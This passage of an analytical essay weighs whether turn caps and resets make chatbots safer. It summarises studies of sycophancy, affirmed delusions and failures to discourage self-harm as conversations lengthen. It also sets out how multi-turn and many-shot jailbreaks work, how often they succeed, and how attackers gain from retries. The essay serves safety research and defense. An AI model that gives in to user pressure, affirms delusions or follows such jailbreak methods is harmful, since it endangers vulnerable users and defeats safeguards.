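If the risk rises steadily, a lower cap is better, and halving the cap roughly halves the risk. If the risk plateaus early, even a cap of five turns does little. The operator would need a cap of one or two turns to get the average down to 2% or 4%, which hardly allows a conversation. Dongre and colleagues' results look most like the early plateau.

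Microsoft's report of trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions suggests that risk jumps late in a conversation. If so, a cap of 15 prevents all the extra risk, and a lower cap annoys users without reducing risk further. If the model instead becomes safer as the conversation grows, a cap increases risk. In the last row, a cap of five nearly quadruples it, because every reset sends the user back to the early turns, which are the least safe.

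### Growing agreement with the user

In several tests, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, increased with the number of turns. *FIGS* (2026) measured it in conversations with five user messages. The first reply accounted for 6% of the failures, and the next four accounted for 17%, 20%, 26% and 31%. If the risk had stayed constant, each reply would have accounted for 20%. This apparent steady rise would have fit entirely within Bing's original cap of five turns.

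However, the users in this test added pressure, flattery and new disclosures as the conversation went on, so the fifth message was probably harder to handle than the first. Models gave in more as pressure built up, but the test did not measure whether length alone has the same effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the same fifth message after four neutral turns.

Results on other questions are mixed. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy about medical questions in 2% to 3% of single-turn trials and 6% to 9% of multi-turn trials, depending on how much fake evidence the user supplied. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that can interpret images. Pressure over several turns increased sycophancy on PathVQA, a dataset of questions about pathology images, but reduced it on the other datasets. For one version of Grok, the odds of sycophancy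 were about 40 times higher in a single turn than over several.

Most tests of this kind are too short to help an operator choose between a cap of 20 turns and a cap of 30. According to *SPINE* (2026), earlier tests often used a single challenge or about five turns. Its own test runs for up to 25 turns, and each challenge is written in response to the model's previous reply.

A chatbot can also give in too early for a turn limit to help. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots that people contact through WhatsApp. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly warned of an emergency in the first turn, then withdrew the warning as soon as the simulated user played down the symptom, even though the user had given no new medical information.

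### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

Some of the most useful experiments compare a fresh conversation with a long one. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a simulated user named Lee, who gradually comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Lee starts out with depression and social withdrawal but no history of psychosis. The researchers sent five models worrying messages from Lee at three points, which 404 Media describes as the first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116 turns.

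GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell into the high-risk group. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did better, and their safeguards grew stronger as the conversation went on, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Kiderült, hogy a nagy chatbotok közül melyek hajlamosabbak pszichózisba kergetni a felhasználóit* (2026). Longer conversations often increased the risk with the other models. So a turn limit that protected Lee from one chatbot could deprive him of better replies from another. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 likely improved because a long history contains more signs that something is wrong.

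*DelusionEval* used real conversations instead, from 18 of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues had studied. The researchers replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and scored the next reply. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With 350 earlier messages (about 175 turns) added, the rate rose to 41.1%.

The researchers also estimated the effect of length after allowing for how often the same behavior had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. Another 100 messages increased delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment or similar relationship behavior by about 6. Replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common, and length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on help with harming oneself or others. Length therefore seems to have some effect beyond leading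 the chatbot to imitate particular earlier replies. But if the rise is steady, lowering a cap from 30 turns to 20 would reduce these problems by only about one percentage point at the end of a session.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the length of the conversation. The share of replies with delusional content ranged from 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. An operator with a bad model would gain far more from replacing it than from shortening its conversations.

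The replayed conversations contained another model's replies, usually GPT-4o's. With a newer model, the conversations might never have gone so wrong, so *DelusionEval* is a better test of how a model continues a bad conversation than of whether it would start one. A model could still realistically have to continue a bad conversation if a service switches models partway through, as OpenAI planned to do for distressed users.

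A long history can also help a chatbot recognize that a user is ill. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per day, from a simulated user who slowly developed psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 first did so between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14. Six others, including GPT-4o, took until at least day 21, and the remaining four never did.

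A cap of 20 turns would have ended the session before any of those six models recognized the problem. After a reset, they might have recognized it sooner, because the later messages were more obviously psychotic, or they might have missed it without the earlier ones. The experiment can't show which, since each model had only one conversation and the user got worse every day. Models that recognized the problem didn't always give good advice. Neither version of GPT-5.1 suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, while Haiku 4.5 recommended professional help and a break so quickly that the researchers called its response premature.

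OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may at first refer a suicidal person to a hotline and later give an unsafe answer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how long such referrals last. In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 public chatbots. In each, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused help up to ten times and then changed the subject. When the user disclosed an intent to die by suicide rather than only passive thoughts of suicide, the chatbots kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals on average, and the odds that they raised the matter again after the change of subject were about ten times higher. A reset just before the change of subject would have removed the disclosure from the chatbot's context.

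### Simulated users and newer models

Simulated users often move too fast. In the scripts of *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the first delusional ideas appear in turns 4 to 6 and become more fixed by turns 7 to 9. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated depression patients with real ones. The simulated patients moved on from describing their problem around turn 3, while more than 40% of the real patients were still describing theirs throughout the first 16 turns. An operator therefore shouldn't set a cap of seven turns just because a model fails at turn 8 of a script. With a real person, the same failure might come much later, or sooner if the person has already told the chatbot a lot.

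Fixed scripts also don't change in response to the chatbot's advice. The scripted user in Sterna and colleagues' study kept getting worse no matter what the model replied, whereas a real person might have called a doctor on day 5. Fixed scripts make models easier to compare, but they probably understate the benefit of a good early reply. *DelusionEval* uses real people's messages, but these also stay the same whatever the new model writes.

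Researchers also almost never test the apps that people use, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compared the apps with direct access to the models in 20-turn conversations. An app can add a system prompt and persistent memory, which may partly explain why GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50% of replies when *DelusionEval* retested it, compared with 86% in the original conversations. But the researchers had deliberately picked conversations that went badly, so a lower figure was to be expected.

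The older results probably overstate how much the best current models drift. Li and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Assistant Axis experiments, at least partly confirmed a user's delusions in 41% of turns. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5%.

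The problem persists in newer models. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 still produced more delusional content when given a longer history. But length can have opposite effects on two models released within weeks of each other, so a cap based on one model's results may be wrong for the next. According to Qubit, newer models had already replaced all five that Nicholls and colleagues tested by late April 2026.

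## Experiments on attacks: how many turns a jailbreak needs

A turn cap is much less effective against deliberate attackers than it can be against drift. Automated attackers often get a harmful answer within five turns, long before a cap of 20 or 30. A cap of five stops some attacks that would have succeeded by turn ten, but the attacker can clear the conversation and try again, and the number of tries depends mostly on the daily cap. A turn cap also doesn't limit the length of each message, and a single message can contain a whole invented conversation.

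Most of the experiments use one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes the user's messages, the target model replies, and a third model judges whether the reply is harmful. This makes thousands of attempts practical, though a skilled person might do better or worse than the attacking model.

### Attacks that succeed within a few turns

The fastest attacks usually needed only one turn. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade other models to answer harmful requests, and allowed it up to five turns per request. They tested it with 543 requests on each of four open models.

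| Target model | Success by turn 1 | Success by turn 2 | Success by turn 3 | Mean turn of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 1.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 1.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 1.37 |

The fourth and fifth turns together raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point. A cap of three turns would therefore have been almost useless against this attacker, and even with a cap of one turn, the attacker would have succeeded on about two-thirds of the requests.

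These are small, fairly old models, and larger ones may take more turns to jailbreak. Feng and colleagues also trained the attacker to be quick by giving it less credit for later successes, which partly explains the low averages. But someone who faces a turn cap has the same incentive, so this is a reasonable test of how attackers might adapt to one. During training, the average turn of the first success fell by roughly one to three turns, depending on the target. When the researchers removed the incentive to be quick, the success rate against the Qwen model fell from 93.0% to 90.4%, and the successes came later. Training for speed therefore didn't lower the attacker's success rate, at least against that model. Experiments that give attackers no reason to hurry probably overstate how many turns they need.

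Results on larger models are less extreme. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine widely used models in ten-turn conversations. They used 70 harmful requests and scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. All the attacking models except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest scores before turn ten.

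DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as attackers, typically stopped requesting harmful information once they had obtained it, so the later drop in their average harm scores doesn't show that the target model's safeguards were working again. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more, and its scores stayed high or continued to rise. A ten-turn cap would have cut Grok 3 Mini off while it was still getting harmful replies, although by then it had often already succeeded.

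Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest score. A single conversation was much less likely to succeed, and its chances depended heavily on the target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to 2.9% of the requests across all four attackers, and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

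When the researchers sent the same requests directly to DeepSeek-V3, without any conversation, it gave a top-scoring reply only 4.3% of the time. The direct requests contained no attempt at persuasion, so they differed from the conversations in more than length, and the low rate doesn't show that a one-turn cap would have prevented nearly all the harm. Feng and colleagues showed with their attacker that persuasion can work in the first message.

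### Five turns compared with ten

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) provides the best evidence on where to set a low cap. The researchers tested two automated attack methods, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on six models, four of them released in 2026. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each attack ran for up to five turns. If it failed, the researchers let it continue for up to five more in the same conversation.

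The first stage stopped at five turns, so all its successes came within that limit. The useful result is how much the extra turns increased the attacks' success.

| Target model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
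| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| **Average** | **41.3%** | **50.1%** | **21.5%** | **35.6%** |

Going from five turns to ten raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points for X-Teaming and 14.2 for ActorBreaker. A cap of five turns would have prevented about 18% of the successes that X-Teaming achieved within ten turns and about 40% of ActorBreaker's, so it would have helped but not stopped most of the successful attacks.

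The benefit may be proportionally larger for models that are harder to attack. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cap of five turns would have prevented 37% of X-Teaming's successes and 46% of ActorBreaker's. These percentages are imprecise because they represent only 13 and 11 requests.

X-Teaming's success rate also fell faster than ActorBreaker's as conversations went on. X-Teaming succeeded on 41% of requests in the first five turns and 15% of the remaining requests in the next five, while the figures for ActorBreaker were 21% and 18%. ActorBreaker would probably have succeeded on more requests after turn ten, and a ten-turn cap would have stopped some of those later successes. The results show no number of turns by which all attacks are finished.

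As with drift, the choice of model matters more than the turn limit. X-Teaming succeeded within five turns on 81% of requests to Llama-3.3-70B and 14% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. That 67-percentage-point gap is more than seven times X-Teaming's average gain from five more turns.

A weakness of this comparison is that the attackers didn't have ten turns from the start. An attacker that expected ten might spend more of them preparing, and so do worse at turn five and better at turn ten. If it knew the cap was five, it might hurry, as Feng and colleagues' attacker did. The figures are therefore a rough estimate of what a five-turn cap would achieve in practice, and I would treat them as an upper estimate if attackers know about the cap.

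Wei and colleagues also found that restarting in a fresh conversation with a shorter history helped more than continuing, with average gains of 17.4 points for X-Teaming and 19.2 for ActorBreaker. A cap that ends a conversation in which the attack is failing may therefore do little to hinder the attacker, or may even help by pushing them to start over.

The last turn before a cap can also make a fairly small difference. In a larger test of X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B, with 1,500 requests from a different collection, 111 attacks succeeded on the fifth turn. Lowering the cap from five turns to four would have stopped those attacks, which were about 7% of all attempts.

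Even this probably overstates the benefit, because finding a successful attack can take more turns than repeating it. In those 111 conversations, about half of the attacker's messages were enough, on average, to get the same result again. A cap is therefore weakest against an attack that someone has already worked out and shared. Feng and colleagues also replayed successful conversations, unchanged, on the other three models in their study. The attacks worked 41% to 67% of the time, depending on which model the conversations came from.

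### Larger budgets of turns and retries

Attackers can use extra turns to continue a conversation, retry a message that failed or start over. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attack methods under two sets of limits. The looser set allowed up to 50 messages to the target and let each method retry and restart as its inventors intended. The tighter set allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

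The larger budget happens to match Microsoft's first daily cap of 50 turns, and the smaller one resembles a single session capped at ten. Comparing them shows roughly how much an attacker gains from the rest of the day's turns, but doesn't separate the effect of longer conversations from that of retries and restarts.

The results for GPT-5 appear below. Each method came with its own judge, and the researchers also counted the successes that three different judges agreed on.

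| Attack method | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, three judges | 10 messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

The tight budget lowered the average success rate from 23% to 15% by the three-judge standard. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, so the highest rate in each column may be more informative than the average. For GPT-5, the highest rate fell by a third, from 37.7% to 25.2%. For GPT-4o, an older model, it fell only from 72.6% to 67.3%, and with 159 requests a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

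Crescendo hardly benefited from the larger message budget. Against GPT-4o, its success rate by its own judge was five points higher with ten messages than with 50, which is probably also chance. A cap of 20 or 30 turns, or a ban on restarts, would do little to stop a method that seldom needs more than ten messages.

The choice of judge often made a bigger difference than the budget. Foot-In-The-Door succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-5 according to its own judge, but on 12% when all three judges had to agree. Combining results from several studies into one curve of success by turn would therefore be a mistake, because a study of five-turn attacks with a lenient judge could easily report more successes than a study of ten-turn attacks with a strict one. Comparisons within a single study, with the same requests and judge, are much more reliable.

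### Harm that peaks near the sixth turn

Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, tested 100 harmful requests on three image generators and kept pushing for worse images after a generator had complied. Another model scored how harmful each image was. The median score rose until about the sixth step and then declined, and in some conversations the later images opposed the harmful message. Mukhopadhyay suggested that operators could make such attacks harder by limiting the length of conversations or repeating the system prompt, but didn't test either measure.

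This result can be consistent with the studies in which attackers succeeded much sooner. Those studies mostly measured when the target first gave a harmful answer, while Mukhopadhyay measured how bad the results became after the target had started to comply. If a text model gives complete instructions in its second reply, later replies can't get much worse, but an image can become more extreme step by step.

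The result supports only a very low cap. A limit of 20 or 30 turns would take effect long after the worst images had appeared. The decline after the sixth step suggests that the operator gains little by cutting off the later part of a conversation. A cap of three or four turns might prevent the peak, unless the attacker responded by escalating faster.

Mukhopadhyay's count also differs from a service's turn counter because it starts with the first image the generator agreed to make. Any earlier refusals would use up additional turns under a cap. Against the generator GPT-Image-2, the attack succeeded on 26% of requests with a budget of two interactions, compared with 67% in the main results. A very short session could therefore have partly protected this generator, as long as the attacker didn't start a new session.

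These results come from a single attack on three systems, with one model as the judge, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about turn six. Operators of text chatbots have more reason to rely on Wei and colleagues' results, which cover more models and don't suggest a peak at that turn.

### Starting again after each failure

A session cap leaves an attacker free to try the same request in a new session. Suppose each session has an independent chance *p* of success. The chance of failing every time in *k* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of succeeding at least once is

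1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Microsoft first limited Bing to five turns per session and 50 per day, which allowed ten full sessions a day. The later limits of 20 and 200 allowed the same number. If an attack succeeds in 5% of sessions, someone who uses all ten has about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

| Chance of success per session | One session | Ten sessions (one day) | 70 sessions (one week) |
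|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Both sets of limits allowed the same number of sessions a day, but an attack would probably succeed more often in 20 turns than in five. If the longer sessions raised the chance of success per session from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in a day would rise from 40% to 65%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because harmful requests differ in difficulty and a model that has refused one of them nine times will probably refuse it again. Suppose a model always complies with one request in 20 and never complies with the others. An attack would then succeed in 5% of sessions, as in the example, but ten attempts per request would still succeed on only 5% of requests. Real models presumably fall between this case and full independence. Whenever some requests are harder than others,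 using the average success rate in the formula overestimates the benefit of retrying.

Attackers can also learn, which has the opposite effect. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each new session, it reaches 14% in the tenth. The chance of at least one success in ten sessions is then 63%, compared with 40% if the chance stays at 5% in every session.

There is some evidence for both effects. Zhang and colleagues measured how an attack's success rate changed as they repeated the full attack. With one of two methods of generating messages, the rate was high within the first few runs, which suggests that later runs were mostly spent on difficult requests. With the other method, the rate rose more gradually to a similar level.

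In Wei and colleagues' experiments, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 41% of requests on the first attempt to 30% of the remaining requests after a fresh start. ActorBreaker's rose from 21% to 24%, even though the easiest requests were already gone. The attackers could build on earlier progress, and some of the new conversations could run past five turns, so the fresh starts weren't exact repetitions of the first attempt. Still, the results make it hard to believe that an attacker who fails in one session has almost no chance in the next.

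The daily cap limits these retries. With *D* turns per day and *c* turns per session, an attacker gets *D*/*c* full sessions per day, so lowering the session cap while keeping the daily cap the same gives them more attempts. This can cancel the benefit of shorter sessions.

Against GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, ActorBreaker succeeded on 8.2% of requests within five turns and 15.1% within ten. This example assumes that each new attempt at a given request has the same chances of success, and that the daily cap is 50 turns.

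| Limits | Full sessions per day | Daily chance with ActorBreaker | Daily chance with X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns per session, 50 per day | 5 | 56% | 71% |
| 5 turns per session, 50 per day | 10 | 57% | 77% |
| 5 turns per session, 25 per day | 5 | 35% | 52% |

Halving the session cap alone doesn't help here, and it slightly helps an attacker who uses X-Teaming. Halving the daily cap as well lowers the risk considerably. The percentages are almost certainly too high, because the requests differ in difficulty. That would also make several short sessions less effective compared with one long one, so a lower session cap might help a little. But a session cap can't be judged from the success rate of a single session when the attacker can have several.

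An attacker can get around a daily cap by coming back the next day or opening another account. In the example with a 5% chance of success per session, an attacker needs 20 sessions on average, or two days at ten sessions a day. That delay would inconvenience someone trying to obtain dangerous instructions but wouldn't stop them. It may still give the operator time to notice repeated attempts, if the operator keeps enough history to connect them.

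### Long dialogues inside a single message

A turn cap also does nothing against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic described in 2024. The attacker sends a single message containing a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. The model may continue the pattern and answer. The message counts as one turn, however many exchanges the invented dialogue contains.

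The attack on Claude 2.0 didn't work at all with five invented exchanges but worked consistently with 256. In a test using yes-or-no questions about harmful personality traits, about 128 exchanges were enough for all five models Anthropic tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. In another test, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the messages reached their maximum length of nearly 70,000 tokens.

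The researchers found that the effect followed a power law. If *n* is the number of invented exchanges and *P* is the probability of a harmful answer, then on average

−log *P* = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is large when a harmful answer is unlikely and zero when it's certain. *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, *α* sets how quickly the resistance wears off as *n* grows, and *K* is a floor that remains even for very long messages. For example, we can apply the formula to a single request using the invented values *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.

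| Invented exchanges | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log *P* | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a harmful answer | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of exchanges halves the left side. A model can therefore pass a short test even though a much longer message would jailbreak it. Models also improve at many harmless tasks according to the same kind of law when their input contains more examples. Anthropic therefore suspected that the attack relies on models' general ability to learn from their input, which would make the attack hard to prevent without making models less useful.

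This also explains why further training gave only limited protection. Standard safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start, but didn't slow the rate at which extra exchanges weakened the model's resistance. In the invented example, doubling *C* to 16 would reduce the chance of a harmful answer at 64 exchanges from 37% to 14%, but an attacker could raise it back to 37% by using 256 exchanges. Anthropic also trained a model specifically to refuse such messages, but this only delayed the attack.

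A small context window would be a more reliable limit. At roughly 270 tokens per exchange, an estimate based on the longest messages, a window of 4,000 tokens holds about 15 exchanges, and a window of a million holds about 3,700. Anthropic's decision to preserve the benefits of longer inputs still seems sensible, because a limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop users from giving the model a long report or a lot of code, and these users vastly outnumber attackers.

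It's also unclear how low the limit would have to be. The power law shows no obvious length below which a message is safe, and the researchers found that combining this attack with others could shorten the message it needed. An operator would have to choose a context window short enough to stop the most effective known combination, then perhaps shorten it again when someone found a more effective one.

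Anthropic cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% by screening messages, a far larger reduction than Wei and colleagues' results suggest for a five-turn cap, although the two figures concern different attacks and models. Screening can also allow long documents. However, it may miss new variations of an attack, and when Anthropic announced the result, it was still studying how much such methods reduced the model's usefulness.

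The attack threatens consumer chatbots less than services that developers reach through their own programs. In its basic form, the attacker must insert invented replies from the assistant, which the ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't allow. Developers can often supply the earlier conversation themselves, so a turn cap in the app would not have applied to them. The app isn't a complete defense, however, because the attack still worked when the researchers changed the format of the dialogue.

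These measurements come from 2023 models, and it's hard to know how well they apply today. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer exchanges, which would suggest that newer, more capable models are more vulnerable. But Anthropic warned other developers before it published the attack, and developers have had more than two years to respond. Some of the 2026 models in Wei and colleagues' study resisted attacks in short conversations better than the older models did, but their low attack success rates don't measure resistance to very long messages.

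A turn cap limits the total amount of text only if the operator also limits message length. With five turns and at most 1,000 tokens per message, a user could send about 18 invented exchanges of average length in a session. In the hypothetical example, the attacker would then have about a 15% chance of success, compared with 61% for 256 exchanges. The same limit would prevent an ordinary user from pasting in a long contract.

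## Experiments on resets, truncation and memory: what is lost with the history

Clearing a conversation often improves a chatbot's answers, as long as the user restates everything that still matters. But it can make the next reply more dangerous, because it removes warnings and rules that may exist nowhere else in the model's input. In experiments, which text the researchers removed mattered more than how much, but turn caps and truncation remove text regardless of its content.

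### Starting over with one complete message

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school math problems, and split each into pieces. One problem asked how long a boy would need to make enough snowballs for a fight. A simulated user began with that question and then revealed at most one fact per turn, such as how many he could make in an hour or how quickly they melted. For comparison, they gave the same models either the original instruction or a list of all the pieces in a single message. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

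When the information arrived piece by piece, models scored 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. When all the pieces arrived in one fresh message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting and rewording the instruction had done little harm. A reset followed by a complete restatement gives a model the same input as this fresh message, so it can recover most of the lost performance.

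In a smaller test on four of the six kinds of task, the researchers also restated the pieces inside the old conversation, either once at the end or at every turn.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in a fresh message | Piece by piece | Restated at the end | Restated at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

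When a task was given piecemeal, restating everything at the end closed only about half of the gap between that score and the score for a fresh message. Models recovered the other half, 14 to 18 points, only when the old conversation was absent. This is fairly strong evidence that a reset can recover performance that a reminder can't. Models guessed missing details and proposed complete answers too early, then relied on those answers. The guesses and early answers stay in the input after a restatement.

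A turn cap wouldn't have prevented the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable as soon as the user spread the information over two turns, well within even Bing's original cap of five. A cap eventually forces users to start again, but they still have to work out what to include in the new conversation.

The models' best attempts at a task were only 16% worse in piecemeal conversations, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. A user who gets a poor answer therefore has a decent chance of getting a better one in a new session. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with that text. This is a manual form of compaction in which the user can correct the summary before reusing it.

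Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to unreliable models. A complete message would help under either explanation because it leaves less to guess. But if Liu and colleagues are right, a reset alone would achieve little, since an incomplete request is just as ambiguous in a new session.

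The simulated conversations also make starting over look easier than it often is, because the simulated user had the whole instruction from the beginning, while many people work out what they want during the conversation. Some tasks don't need a fresh start. When the two GPT-4o models translated a document a few sentences at a time, their performance didn't fall, because they could translate each part separately.

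### Which replies do the damage

The problem persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models, and all did worse when the information arrived in pieces. On a 0-to-1 scale, scores fell by 0.193 for GPT-4o and by 0.137 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, a drop about 30% smaller.

The researchers then edited the finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Chance probably explains some of these reversals. When the researchers repeated 60 edits from a related experiment twice, only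 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

The edit helped most on tasks that involved calling software functions, but it made code worse. Later code often builds on earlier code, so a model that can't read its own draft has to reconstruct it.

To check whether shorter input explained the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Across 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the longer replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. The content of the earlier replies had caused the harm, not their length. Removing long stretches of text can therefore help only if they contain the harmful replies.

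A reply's age was a poor guide to whether replacing it would help. In 237 conversations that had gone wrong, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. On average, 31.5% of the replacements improved the final answer, 10.8% made it worse and the rest changed nothing. Replacing replies near the start helped slightly more, but the number of turns between a reply and the final request made almost no difference. These results support truncation weakly at best. The conversations averaged only about seven turns, so the pattern could differ in much longer ones.

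*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter histories on real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered users' messages with the full history and with several reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which replies were better. The models often did as well as with the full history, or better, when each earlier reply was cut to one sentence or when only the latest exchange was kept. Deleting the whole history made their replies clearly worse.

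The model's old replies sometimes caused errors. One user asked for code to analyze data with one method, and later asked for code using a different method. The model carried over a setting from its first answer that didn't belong in the new code, but it wrote the code correctly when that answer was left out of the input.

Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages could stand on their own. The rest depended at least partly on earlier messages, so a reset at an arbitrary point has roughly a two-in-three chance of coming just before one of these. The user can usually fix this by explaining again. The judge compared quality and relevance, not safety. Losing the mention of a nut allergy from the first turn would barely change an average quality score, because it doesn't affect most later replies, but it could make one recipe dangerous.

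### A harmless request beside an earlier threat

Suppose a man tells a chatbot in the third turn that he wants to hurt his former girlfriend, and in the twelfth asks for help finding the new address of someone he has lost touch with. The model has good reason to refuse if its input still includes the third turn. But if a ten-turn cap has cleared the conversation in between, the input includes only the request for the address, which many people make for innocent reasons.

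A reset can destroy a lot of information about who intends harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask for help finding someone, and 100 of them intend harm. If the model reads only the request, the chance that a given user intends harm is 1 in 10,000, far too low to justify refusing everyone. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 made a threat earlier in the conversation, and so did 500 other people who were angry or joking. About 11% of the 560 people who made a threat intend harm, roughly a thousand times the original share. A model with the history can be careful with those 560 and help everyone else, although it will still miss the 40 who never made a threat.

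In May 2026, OpenAI introduced notes meant to carry such warnings from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these "safety summaries" as short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long, so it's unclear whether a note about the man's threat would still exist if he asked for the address a month later.

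OpenAI tested the update in cases where the risk became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, and it's unclear whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points, which would imply very different results.

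| Safe responses before the update | After a relative increase of 52% | After an increase of 52 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 72% |
| 40% | 61% | 92% |
| 60% | 91% | Impossible |

Under either reading, the starting rate was at most about 66%, because a 52% relative increase from there reaches 100%. So at least a third of the responses in this test fell short before the update. The cases were deliberately difficult, so that share would be much too high as an estimate for ordinary use. The update also included new training on how to use context, so the notes may account for only part of the gain.

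In long single conversations, where no reset had removed anything, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The model evidently had to connect the earlier messages with the later request, not just have them in its input.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters more, because an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT suspicious of someone who had only quoted a threat from a novel. An average of 4.34 could reflect many small errors or a few serious ones. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 and every note scored either 1 or 5 for accuracy, about one in six scored 1. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and those written without them, so most people probably lose little from the system.

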